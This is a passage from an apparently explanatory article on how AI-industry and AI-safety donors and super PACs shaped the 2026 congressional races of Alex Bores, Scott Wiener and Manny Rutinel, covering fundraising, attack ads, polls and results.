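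The count also leaves out everyone in the AI safety community who works elsewhere. Transformer found donors at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which study AI safety, and at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in effective altruism. An early count in Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving* shows $95,190 to Bores and $71,380 to Wiener from the grantmaker's employees. That was more than employees of either OpenAI or Google had given Bores. Adding the $95,190 to the technology companies' $357,000 raises the identifiable share of his money from 12% to about 16%.

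Even this wider list misses students, academics, people between jobs and anyone at an unrelated company. In June, for example, an FEC notice of late gifts to Bores listed a donor from the trading firm Jane Street. The entry doesn't show that person's views on AI. The campaign had better information, because it had a separate donation page for AI safety supporters. ActBlue's *Alex Bores* page said that he had been fighting to "promote AI safety", which would have appealed to them. But donors who cared about AI and used the ordinary page would still have gone uncounted.

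### Did it matter that the money came from outside the district?

Donors' addresses give another rough measure of AI safety support, and they caused Bores some trouble. City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* analysed the $2.2 million he raised in 2025, including the proceeds of the launch-day drive. About a quarter of the money came from New York State and almost half from California. Berkeley, with about 122,000 people, supplied 17%, while Manhattan, with about 1.7 million, supplied 16%, so Berkeley gave roughly 15 times as much per resident.

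City & State attributed this partly to Bores's career in technology and partly to West Coast networks such as effective altruism. Berkeley's 17% comes to about $380,000, more than employees of the five technology companies had given in total by the end of March. Some of those employees live in Berkeley, so the two figures overlap. But Anthropic and OpenAI are based across the bay in San Francisco, and Californians have few ordinary reasons to fund a state legislator running in Manhattan. AI safety supporters may well have supplied a third or more of Bores's early money, although the public record cannot confirm it.

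His main rivals raised much more of their money locally. Manhattan supplied 68% of Lasher's contributions and 41% of Schlossberg's. Lasher's campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, called him a New York patriot and joked that "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". Schlossberg had less ground to criticize out-of-state fundraising, because he had held a fundraiser in San Francisco with the comedian David Letterman and his spokesperson had boasted of donations from all 50 states.

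Bores's spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said that he was raising money from "ordinary Americans wherever he can get it" to fight a super PAC that was spending $10 million against him. But people who can give a candidate $7,000 are not very ordinary. The super PAC did oppose Bores, but much of the California money arrived on the day he announced, before the attacks had begun.

The other reply was that Bores had also done well locally, with the second-highest total from Manhattan and the district of any candidate still in the race. City & State confirmed that he had raised more than $260,000 in the district, which it described as in line with his top competitors. But applying the magazine's percentages to each candidate's total gives about $950,000 from Manhattan for Lasher, $450,000 for Schlossberg and $350,000 for Bores. That would make Bores third in Manhattan as a whole, though he may have been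 second within the district, which excludes Lower and northern Manhattan.

Still, the reply answers part of the criticism. The 12% figure is low mainly because Bores raised so much elsewhere. If he had refused all money from California, his local share would have almost doubled with no added support in Manhattan. The amount he raised locally is a better test of local support, and by that measure he was a serious candidate but well behind Lasher. Even that amount partly reflects his past work, since current and former employees of Palantir, his former employer, gave 5% of his money from the district.

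### Did employees follow their employers?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations, according to Transformer, so its employees' gifts went to the side the company favoured. The employees may have followed the company's lead, or people who worry about AI risk may choose to work there.

Some OpenAI employees split with Brockman. Sixteen gave Bores $86,000, and 17 gave Wiener $93,000. The donations were large, averaging more than $5,000 per donor for each candidate. Zhao Li, who studies companies' political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing". Li said such workers are hard to replace and presumably have secure jobs, which makes it easier for them to oppose an executive publicly.

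Brockman's position was not quite the same as OpenAI's. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced a bill to regulate AI development, and that OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the company had suggested using RAISE and SB 53 as models for federal law. So the employees who gave to Bores were opposing their president's political spending, but their views on these laws were fairly close to the policy OpenAI had come to support in public. OpenAI said that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

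Few employees at either company gave. The 16 OpenAI donors to Bores were a tiny part of its workforce of thousands, and Transformer noted that many of OpenAI's largest donors seemed to work in areas related to AI safety. Their gifts show that some safety-minded employees felt free to disagree with Brockman, but show almost nothing about the views of colleagues who didn't give.

Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher, told Mission Local that he gave to Wiener partly because no law required AI companies to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents. Turner had publicly resigned from DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, so he was unlikely to be following its lead. Six Google employees, mostly senior managers, gave a total of $18,500 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. None of the six appears in Transformer's lists of Google employees who gave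 to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced AnthroPAC, its political action committee, which is funded by employees' voluntary contributions and planned to support candidates from both parties. Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to campaigns. Employees had contributed $119,019 by the time of Transformer's article and $360,074 by its later count. They had begun giving directly to Bores six months before AnthroPAC existed, and because he refused PAC money, none of AnthroPAC's funds could have gone to his campaign.

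## How did industry opposition shape Alex Bores's race in Manhattan?

Leading the Future attacked Bores for seven months, and on 23 June 2026 he lost by 4,303 votes, about four percentage points, to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Many of Bores's supporters still thought the attacks had helped him. The attacks brought him national press coverage and wealthy defenders, but they also linked him to immigration enforcement, and the defenders' money let his rivals call him the candidate of another AI company.

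### From the RAISE Act to Palantir

On 16 November 2025, Bores received a call telling him that the super PAC Leading the Future had made him its main target. The group promised to spend "millions" against him, and three weeks later it raised this to at least $10 million, Bores recalled in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). On 17 November, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the group announced that it was targeting Bores. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the United States in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

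Bores admitted that the news rattled him, but he soon made use of it. On the day of the announcement, he told a workshop in Washington that he was simply forwarding the group's message to his constituents. He was one of more than half a dozen candidates, and none of the others faced such a wealthy opponent. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy organization that supported him, immediately said that the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Nu Wexler, a consultant who had worked for Google, Facebook and Twitter, agreed that the group's attacks had made Bores stand out from the other candidates, but thought the attention would do him more harm than good if millions of dollars of advertising then defeated him.

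Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate, released the first advertisement in December, while Hochul was considering whether to weaken the bill. Think Big argued that RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", lead to job losses in New York and fail to keep people safe. The advertisement also showed a newspaper report that supporters of effective altruism had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted for Hochul, then a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Think Big had put in an orange jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried had been a major funder of effective altruist causes before his fraud conviction. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said he wanted voters to see Bores as part of a "doomer" movement.

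Bores did have a connection, though the advertisement exaggerated it. In the last quarter of 2025, donors affiliated with AI safety groups gave him about $420,000, and employees of major AI laboratories gave another $364,000. Together, these donations made up about 35% of what he raised that quarter.

Six weeks later, Think Big changed the subject with a second advertisement, which attacked Bores's work at Palantir and claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Raids by the immigration agency and a fatal shooting by its agents in Minnesota were leading the news. Vlasto called this "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary. Bores had predicted that the group would attack him on almost anything but AI rules, because polls showed that most voters wanted them.

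Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and helped lead its federal government business for the last year and a half. He said he never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) found no evidence against this, but noted that the controversy over ICE had begun well before he left. The advertisement therefore went further than the known facts, but Bores's account of leaving on principle did not explain why he had stayed so long.

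Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the television stations. It complained that Think Big had placed the advertisement too late on a Friday for stations to withdraw it over the weekend. Vlasto refused to back down and called on Bores to disclose everything he had done and earned at Palantir. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was himself one of Leading the Future's backers, but Vlasto said Lonsdale's money had gone to the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big.

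By mid-February, Think Big had put $1 million into attacking Bores over Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Bores used the attention to publish a national AI plan that called for independent safety tests of powerful models, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and an "AI dividend" paid for by taxes on large AI companies.

Public First entered the race a week later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported on 19 February that the network's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores, after Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him. In its first advertisement, the group said "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Both sides kept increasing their spending until the primary, and the groups supporting Bores ultimately spent far more. AdImpact, which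 tracks political advertising, counted over $26 million of advertisements from all sources. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* ranked that total second among House primaries in recent history.

### Defeat or deterrence?

Vlasto described the campaign as an ordinary attempt to beat a candidate, saying that when his group entered a race, it ran the campaign that was "most effective". Bores also thought the industry had practical reasons to keep him out of Congress, because he had already beaten it once in Albany and understood its business.

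Adam Billen of Encode AI, a small advocacy group that favours AI regulation, instead thought Leading the Future cared less about Bores than about the legislators watching him, and wanted "to scare other legislators into submission". On this account, the RAISE advertisement showed politicians what would lead the group to oppose them, and the Palantir advertisement showed how damaging that opposition could be. Bores said Leading the Future's founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

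People who held this view usually pointed to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake opposed Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, and she lost. The industry's super PACs spent over $130 million in that year's general elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Congress then passed major cryptocurrency legislation. Vlasto had worked for Fairshake. Neyman was among those who thought Leading the Future was copying Fairshake's strategy.

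Fairshake could have influenced Congress by electing allies as well as by creating fear. The cryptocurrency industry helped elect Brown's opponent, Bernie Moreno, and two Democratic senators who later voted for a landmark cryptocurrency bill. Leading the Future had no such ally to elect in Manhattan, and it endorsed none of Bores's rivals. Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE, and Schlossberg complained that the law was "watered down". If the group only wanted a representative who favoured light regulation, removing Bores did little to get one.

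That is the best evidence for the deterrence account. The early announcement also fits, because a group trying to warn other politicians needed them to know whom it was attacking and why. It had little reason to give an obscure candidate months of free publicity if it only wanted to keep him from winning. The group also chose a race that Bores was likely to lose anyway. Someone familiar with AI groups' spending summarised the plan as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory".

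The amount spent is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Leading the Future's side spent about $1.9 million less than the $10 million it had pledged, although the network had plenty of money left. Perhaps it had already sent its message, or it thought Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher made more attacks unnecessary.

The aims of defeating Bores and deterring others are compatible. A warning works best if its target loses, so a group trying to deter others would still choose the advertisements most likely to cost Bores votes. The Palantir attack is therefore consistent with either aim.

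Leading the Future said that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China, and that Congress should set one national standard. It did not give deterrence as a reason. A spokesperson told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (2026) that the group had opposed the original RAISE bill but accepted the amended version.

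A preference for federal rules alone cannot explain the group's opposition to Bores, because he was trying to move from a state legislature to Congress, where the group said AI policy belonged. It must have objected to the kind of federal law he would write, and it called his views extreme. In 2025, AI companies had twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress had made little progress on a national standard. Until Congress acted, blocking the state laws would have left frontier developers with few legal duties.

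### Did the attacks help him?

The attacks helped Bores most clearly by drawing press coverage. National newspapers do not usually follow a two-term state legislator, but *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* both presented the primary as a war over AI. Nichols wrote that no other story in the race had attracted as much attention as this one, even with a Kennedy and one of Trump's best-known critics running (*How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, 2026). An Associated Press reporter concluded in early June that the spending "seemed to elevate his campaign, rather than damage him" (ABC News, *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district*, 2026).

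It is harder to show that the coverage won votes. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. No public poll of the final field can confirm this, because the earliest date from February, almost three months after the announcement. If Calvin was right, the first months of publicity did little, since Bores was still at 9% in an early February poll.

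He did rise after that, but so did Lasher. The table averages the public polls from either end of the spring.

| | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five polls, 4 February to 13 March | 14% | 12% | 22% | 14% |
| Four polls, 6 to 17 May | 22% | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Primary result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% |

Bores gained about eight points between the two sets of polls, and Lasher gained nearly nine without super PAC attacks to raise his profile. Schlossberg, who began with the best-known name, fell by seven. The simplest explanation is that voters learned more about the candidates and settled on the two sitting legislators. The polls also disagreed widely. In the last week of February, one firm had Bores at 20% and two others had him at 11%, a gap larger than his entire rise in the averages.

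Lasher benefited from Nadler's endorsement on 9 February (Ballotpedia, *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, 2026) and from Bloomberg's money, which followed. Without that support for Lasher, Bores's rise might have looked more impressive. Lasher's rise does not prove that the attacks were useless to Bores, but it shows that a candidate could rise as fast for reasons other than attacks.

Prediction markets reacted slowly too. On Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning stayed at about 10% when Leading the Future named him. By April his chance had risen to about 30%, behind Lasher at 45%, but by then several candidates had also withdrawn and Public First was advertising for Bores.

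His fundraising is even weaker evidence of a backlash. Bores raised about $1.2 million at his launch, four weeks before the announcement, and about $1 million more by the end of the year. He then raised about $640,000 from January to March 2026 and $780,000 from April to 3 June. That total of roughly $1.4 million was half what Schlossberg raised in the same period and only slightly more than Lasher raised. However, many of his keenest supporters had already given the maximum in the autumn, so they could not give again in response to the attacks.

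Bores's supporters could respond through super PACs, where a backlash is easiest to trace. Brad Carson, a former congressman, helped found Public First expressly to counter Leading the Future. Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire, said his decision to help Bores "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". The threats had come from Leading the Future, which OpenAI does not run, but Larsen was clearly responding to them. AI groups spent $19 million supporting Bores. Some of that money would probably have come anyway, because he had written the law these donors cared about most, but it seems unlikely that all of it would have come without the industry's opposition.

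Bores also benefited from endorsements by the city's main teachers' union, its largest municipal union, its Central Labor Council and Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the East Side in Congress for thirty years. The Schlossberg campaign's reputation for disorganisation helped him too. AI itself may have won Bores fewer votes than the coverage suggested. Rogelberg cites a national survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI had gained more importance for voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

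The attacks probably helped Bores stand out in a crowded field. There is much less evidence that they helped him against Lasher once the race had narrowed to the two of them. Neyman believed they had raised his chances overall, but he formed that view in April, before Think Big had spent most of its money.

### "Bought and sold"

By June the outside money had become one of the main issues of the campaign, and Bores's rivals used it against him. He was the main target at a televised debate on 4 June. Within minutes, Lasher said Bores was telling only "half the story" by complaining about one AI company while Anthropic and a crypto billionaire paid to elect him. At another point in the campaign, Schlossberg told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

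Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" Three of the five ads in the debate's commercial break were about him. In the first, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, and one used a robotic voice to portray the super PAC that Trump's donors had built to destroy him. Conway, who was running on a promise to remove Trump from office, compared the evening to "a triangular firing squad".

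Like Bores's rivals, Vlasto of Leading the Future said that, as he had predicted, Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. The group also told The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war. In this race, Leading the Future's side spent first. Think Big had run two advertisements and spent over $1 million before Public First spent anything on Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made a broader and more plausible claim, that the industry had created Leading the Future because Anthropic was supporting state AI laws.

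Bores answered that he had passed the strongest AI safety law in the country, and that everyone who wanted AI regulation, "from teachers to tech workers", had united on his side. Carson denied that Public First was Anthropic's tool, and said it had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

Both positions were partly true. Teachers' and professors' unions and the progressive Working Families Party helped fund Guardrails Alliance, one of the super PACs supporting Bores. But The American Prospect reported that its first advertisements cost just $250,000, a tiny part of the money spent for him. People who worked at Anthropic or had invested in it supplied much more, even though the company said its own donation could not go to federal campaigns. Adam Green, who sat on the board of the nonprofit linked to Guardrails Alliance, accepted part of the criticism. He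 said Anthropic "doesn't have clean hands" when it accuses rival companies of pursuing their own interests.

Calling Bores a "pawn" was an overstatement. RAISE applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and Bores wrote it before any super PAC took an interest in him. Critics of Anthropic, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, reply that the company wants such rules because they would hold back its competitors. That might explain why people at Anthropic liked Bores, but it is not evidence that they controlled him.

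Bores also described the money selectively. In his 16 June article, he warned of "tens of millions of dollars in attack ads" and said that only organised people could answer organised money. Think Big never spent as much as $10 million against him, and he did not mention that groups on his own side had already spent more than that. A voter who learned this from Lasher could reasonably have felt misled.

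### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Most polls had shown a close race. The last May poll, by Emerson College, had Lasher ahead by 22% to 20%, according to Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026). A poll by AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, also put Lasher first but greatly overstated his lead, at 32% to 21%.

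Local loyalties explain a good deal of the outcome. Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and Bores the Upper East Side. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* called it predictable that the contest came down to these two. Nadler had relied on the same West Side base when he beat Maloney in 2022. Lasher won that area comfortably, but he also carried many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected to go to Bores. Bores did best in younger neighbourhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. The results by neighbourhood don't show whether the Palantir advertisements cost Bores votes near home or older voters there preferred the candidate whom Nadler and Hochul had endorsed.

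Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). He was in his first term in the Assembly but had worked for both Nadler and Bloomberg. He did not run as an opponent of AI regulation. He co-sponsored RAISE and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and in an interview Bores could not name one policy on which they disagreed. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He won the general election in November.

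Each side had an explanation ready in case it lost. Six days before the vote, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way". On primary day, a spokesperson for Public First's Democratic super PAC said that a two-way race between RAISE's author and one of its co-sponsors proved that Leading the Future's plan had backfired. After the primary, Calvin said the backlash had carried Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

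Carson's claim was a little too optimistic. His network had spent millions because it thought Bores would be better than Lasher. Kovacevich thought the network had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion", and it could not say that about Lasher, whom it had opposed. A member who writes AI safety bills and persuades colleagues to support them is also more valuable to the movement than one who only votes for them, which is why donors said they chose Bores.

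NOTUS described the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election, but Vlasto did not claim credit. He said only that Leading the Future would keep supporting candidates who favoured a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss. The group may also have had little to celebrate, since the winner had promised similar regulation and had just told both companies to keep their distance.

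## What happened in Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco and Manny Rutinel's in Colorado?

Wiener and Rutinel both won on 3 November 2026, and neither faced anything like the attack on Bores. AI was one of many policy topics in San Francisco and hardly came up in Colorado, where most of the money that reporters linked to the technology industry went through Latino political groups.

### Wiener's head start

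Wiener had been preparing for years to run for Pelosi's seat, and his ambition was no secret. By the time he declared in October 2025, his exploratory committee, an account for someone still deciding whether to run, had raised about $934,000. That is about a third of his campaign's 2025 receipts, which appear to include it. Mission Local reported that when Pelosi announced at a labour hall in September 2023 that she would seek another term, the crowd stood and cheered, but one of Wiener's backers stayed in his seat and typed a series of furious texts.

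Most people expected Wiener to wait until Pelosi retired. In the Bay Area Reporter's *Political Notebook*, he said he hadn't waited because a serious challenger had already entered the race and the Trump administration was saying it would send National Guard troops to patrol San Francisco. His time in the state Senate would also run out in 2028.

Wiener had built most of his local reputation on issues other than AI. KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) called him a "bulldog" for passing laws to get more housing built and noted his support for LGBTQ+ rights. According to Mission Local (2026), he began working on AI safety only in 2023, after meeting San Franciscans who feared that AI models might soon carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or escape control. By then he had been a state senator for more than six years,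 so AI safety donors were joining a coalition that already existed.

### Why didn't AI divide the candidates?

Wiener's two main rivals in the June primary, Connie Chan and Saikat Chakrabarti, also wanted to regulate AI. Wiener proposed national rules that would build on the kind he had passed in California. Large developers would have to publish their safety measures, and outside testers would check that they met minimum standards. Companies that broke the rules would face large fines, and a court could order them to stop developing a model if they paid the fines but kept breaking the rules.

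Chakrabarti's plan was stricter in that it called for a federal AI safety agency that would license companies to train models once they had agreed to meet its standards. Chan had no formal technology platform. She suspected that AI might be "a tech bubble" and cared most about preventing mass job losses. She and Chakrabarti both supported a moratorium on new data centres, which Wiener opposed.

A voter who mainly wanted to slow AI down therefore had some reason to choose one of Wiener's opponents. Wiener had already passed a law, which gave AI safety donors a good reason to prefer him, but it is hard to build a campaign on that record when every candidate on stage agrees that Congress should act.

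The candidates' disagreements were about Israel and taxes. According to The Intercept's *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries* (2026), all three supported government health insurance for everyone and wanted to abolish or defund ICE. But Chakrabarti called for a complete arms embargo on Israel, while Wiener and Chan favoured conditions on offensive weapons. Protesters disrupted some of Wiener's events over his earlier opposition to a ceasefire in Gaza. By then he had accused Israel of genocide, and according to JNS he resigned as co-chair of the legislature's Jewish caucus in February after making the accusation.

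### The primary and Chakrabarti's millions

Chakrabarti spent the most. *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (Redmond, 2026) reports that he spent more than $8 million, nearly all of it his own money, and had 16,000 votes in the early count. That is about $500 per vote, but the final figure will have been lower because tens of thousands of ballots across the city were still uncounted. In the same early count, Wiener had 41% and Chan had 28%. Chan was 13 points ahead of Chakrabarti when the Associated Press called second place for her.

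Outside groups had also worked against Chakrabarti as he rose in the polls. Abundant Future, the super PAC that supported Wiener, sent voters a mock holiday postcard in which Chakrabarti sent "greetings from Maryland", to suggest that he was an outsider. The super PAC spent over $400,000 opposing him in the last two weeks of May alone, Mission Local found. Shortly before the vote, Drop Site News reported that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC and an allied group had given money to a super PAC supporting Chan. Chakrabarti said they were trying to keep him out of the November election. Chan called his claims "absurd and laughable" and repeated her pledge not to accept AIPAC's money.

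Abundant Future's attacks probably helped Chan too, because she was competing with Chakrabarti for second place. Wiener's supporters may have preferred to face her in November, or they may have thought Chakrabarti's fortune made him a dangerous opponent. Either way, AI safety plainly had not motivated the main attack from Wiener's side, since Chakrabarti wanted to license AI developers and turn struggling AI companies into public utilities.

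### The November election

Chan entered the general election with endorsements from Pelosi, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, and Chakrabarti then endorsed her too. According to OccupySF's *Chakrabarti offers 220 jobs backing Chan congressional bid*, he turned his campaign committee into a super PAC called SF Solidarity to support her and offered jobs to about 220 of his campaign workers.

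Wiener's supporters included California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Jerry Nadler, who had backed Lasher over Bores in Manhattan. Wiener and Bores had both written AI safety laws, so those laws are unlikely to have decided either of Nadler's endorsements.

KQED reported that Wiener held a steady lead in the polls throughout the race, even after Pelosi sided with Chan. Chan conceded on the afternoon of 4 November, after a new batch of results left her well behind (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). That evening, Wiener led by 97,876 votes to 78,594, or 55.5% to 44.5%, with an estimated 57% of ballots counted (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes San Francisco congressional race*).

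Chan expected the gap to narrow, but she would have needed about 57% of the remaining ballots to win, after getting less than 45% of those already counted.

### Was Wiener the technology industry's candidate?

Critics on the left objected to Wiener's industry support. Redmond called him a "corporate Democrat" backed by the technology and property industries. Another article on the same local news site, 48 Hills (2026), mocked a fundraising message in which Wiener warned that his opponents would "spend whatever it takes to stop us". Its author said that no Republican was in the race and that right-wing groups would much rather have Wiener than Chan. The author's daughter worked for Chan's campaign, but other reporting supports the basic facts about Wiener's donors.

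The Intercept reported that the property industry was consistently among the top donors to Wiener's state Senate campaigns. Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who also helped Bores, gave Wiener's committee the maximum $7,000 and also funded Abundant Future. Jeremy Mack, who runs the Phoenix Project, said donors like Larsen and the venture capitalist Garry Tan probably expected a return on such gifts.

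The critics thought the return would be Wiener's opposition to two tax proposals heading for the November ballot. One was a one-time state tax of 5% on the wealth of California's billionaires. The other was a local tax on companies in San Francisco whose chief executives earned at least 100 times as much as their typical worker. Larsen had given $700,000 to the campaign against the local tax, and he and his company, Ripple, had put $10 million into a group fighting the state one. Wiener came out against both, and SEIU California, one of the state's largest unions, withdrew its endorsement of him.

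Wiener gave policy reasons, saying that the local tax would interfere with the mayor's plans for economic recovery and that California already relied too much on unstable income from wealthy taxpayers. But he had supported an earlier version of the tax on executive pay in 2020, and this change of position is the critics' best evidence. It does not prove that donors changed his mind. His record on such taxes was already mixed, since he had opposed a local tax on big businesses in 2018.

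Asked about his backers, Wiener has said that he and his wealthiest donors "have agreements and disagreements", and he often points to his AI bills. Most AI companies opposed SB 1047. One of his AI bills angered Tan, who supported him anyway. Wiener also fought large companies before his AI bills, passing a net neutrality law soon after he entered the state Senate despite opposition from telecom and cable companies. The law requires internet providers to treat all websites equally.

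That reply is convincing on AI but not on taxes. Wiener showed by passing SB 53 that he was willing to annoy some of his donors, but someone can regulate AI developers and still protect billionaires from a wealth tax. Even his technology bills did not always conflict with his backers' interests. In 2026 he and Tan worked together on a failed bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. It would have restrained Apple and Google, and probably benefited the startups that Tan's firm, Y Combinator, helps to launch.

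The technology money in this race also came from people who wanted different things. Some investors liked Wiener's housing policy and his position on taxes, and had backed him for years. AI safety donors liked him because of his AI bill, which many in the industry had fought. Larsen belonged to both groups. Calling all of this industry support is misleading because AI companies had opposed Wiener on the issue that brought him national attention.

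### Did the AI industry spend against Wiener?

The Information reported in late June that the super PACs on the two sides of the AI question were not facing each other in any race besides the one in Manhattan, "at least not so far". Public First was already supporting Wiener by then, and it put in a further $3 million in October. Wiener would have been an obvious target for the other side, since Fortune (2026) traces AI companies' serious involvement in elections to the 2024 fight over his bill, SB 1047.

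The industry probably did not run a hidden campaign for Chan. Known outside spending for her was only about $2 million, and some of it came from groups with other reasons to get involved. Leading the Future could have made smaller purchases that this figure misses, but an effort like the $8 million one against Bores would have been hard to overlook.

Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in its accounts at the end of June, according to Axios, so a shortage of money cannot explain its absence. The industry was also active elsewhere in California. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Meta was funding super PACs aimed at AI policy in California and Texas, and that Google and Meta were both backing another focused on California's legislative races. State legislators can pass another law like SB 53, so a company worried about state laws had good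 reason to spend on those races.

Leading the Future does not seem to have explained why it did not oppose Wiener, so any account of its reasons is speculation. One possibility is that it saw nothing to gain from helping his opponents, who also favoured regulation. But the same was true in Manhattan, where Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

A better explanation is that Wiener was likely to win, since he led the polls throughout the race. If the network attacked Bores to frighten other legislators, it needed a target who might lose. Spending millions against Wiener and failing would have shown legislators that they could write AI laws and still win elections.

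An attack on Wiener would also have been awkward for the network's allies. Wealthy technology investors supported Wiener, while Chan was running against their influence and could hardly have welcomed help from an AI super PAC. By the time the general election campaign was fully under way, the Manhattan race had also shown how quickly an attack could attract millions of dollars in support for its target. Any of these reasons might have been enough to deter the network, and it may have had others.

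### Rutinel's two elections

Colorado's 8th congressional district runs from Denver's northern suburbs to Greeley. Either party could win it, unlike the seats Bores and Wiener sought. Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Gabe Evans (R) and Manny Rutinel (D) are running* (2026) shows that a Democrat, Yadira Caraveo, won the seat by 0.7 percentage points in 2022 and lost it to Evans by 0.8 points in 2024. Forecasters rated the 2026 election a toss-up.

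Rutinel entered the race soon after Evans won, according to Westword's *Colorado State Rep Manny Rutinel Is Running for Gabe Evans’s Congress Seat*. His campaign said it raised more than $500,000 in the first 48 hours and passed $1 million within six weeks, from over 23,000 people, according to news reports collected in Manny for Colorado's *News and press Releases*. The average contribution was less than $35, and more than 99% were under $100. These are the campaign's own numbers, but they indicate a much broader base of small donors than either Bores or Wiener had.

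Rutinel's main opponent for the Democratic nomination was Shannon Bird, a former state representative. Unlike in the New York and San Francisco races, the leading Democrats had disagreed about a major AI bill. Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) reported that Bird had opposed the 2024 bill Rutinel co-sponsored because she thought it went too far and would stifle innovation. Colorado later repealed that law and replaced it with weaker rules, so Rutinel could not campaign on a landmark law that was about to take effect.

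*Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (Colorado Sun, 2026) described Rutinel and Shannon Bird as aligned on nearly every political issue. Rutinel argued that the district, which has the largest Latino population of any in Colorado, should have a Latino representative. He also talked about the cost of living, cuts to health care and his childhood on food stamps. He won on 30 June. *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary in Colorado’s 8th Congressional District* (Toomer, 2026) gave a partial count of 60.9% for Rutinel and 34.4% for Bird.

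Republicans then attacked his past as an activist. The party's national chairman called him a "lifelong vegan and Green New Deal activist", though Rutinel said he was no longer a vegan (CPR News, 2026). During the primary he had already moved towards the centre on fracking, an important industry in the district. In *Colorado Dem Manny Rutinel Flip Flops on Meat and Oil*, an article in a conservative outlet, Barton (2026) accused him of going to great lengths to distance himself from his campaigns against meat and oil.

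Rutinel beat Evans anyway (Associated Press, *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House*, 2026). Doerfler (2026) called the result an upset in *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win*. The seat went to a new representative for the third time in a row.

### How much AI money was there in Colorado?

Axios counted $5.5 million in television ads that outside groups with ties to the technology industry ran for Rutinel or against Bird. It reported that the spending appeared linked to Rutinel's support for AI regulation, a description that fits only part of the money well.

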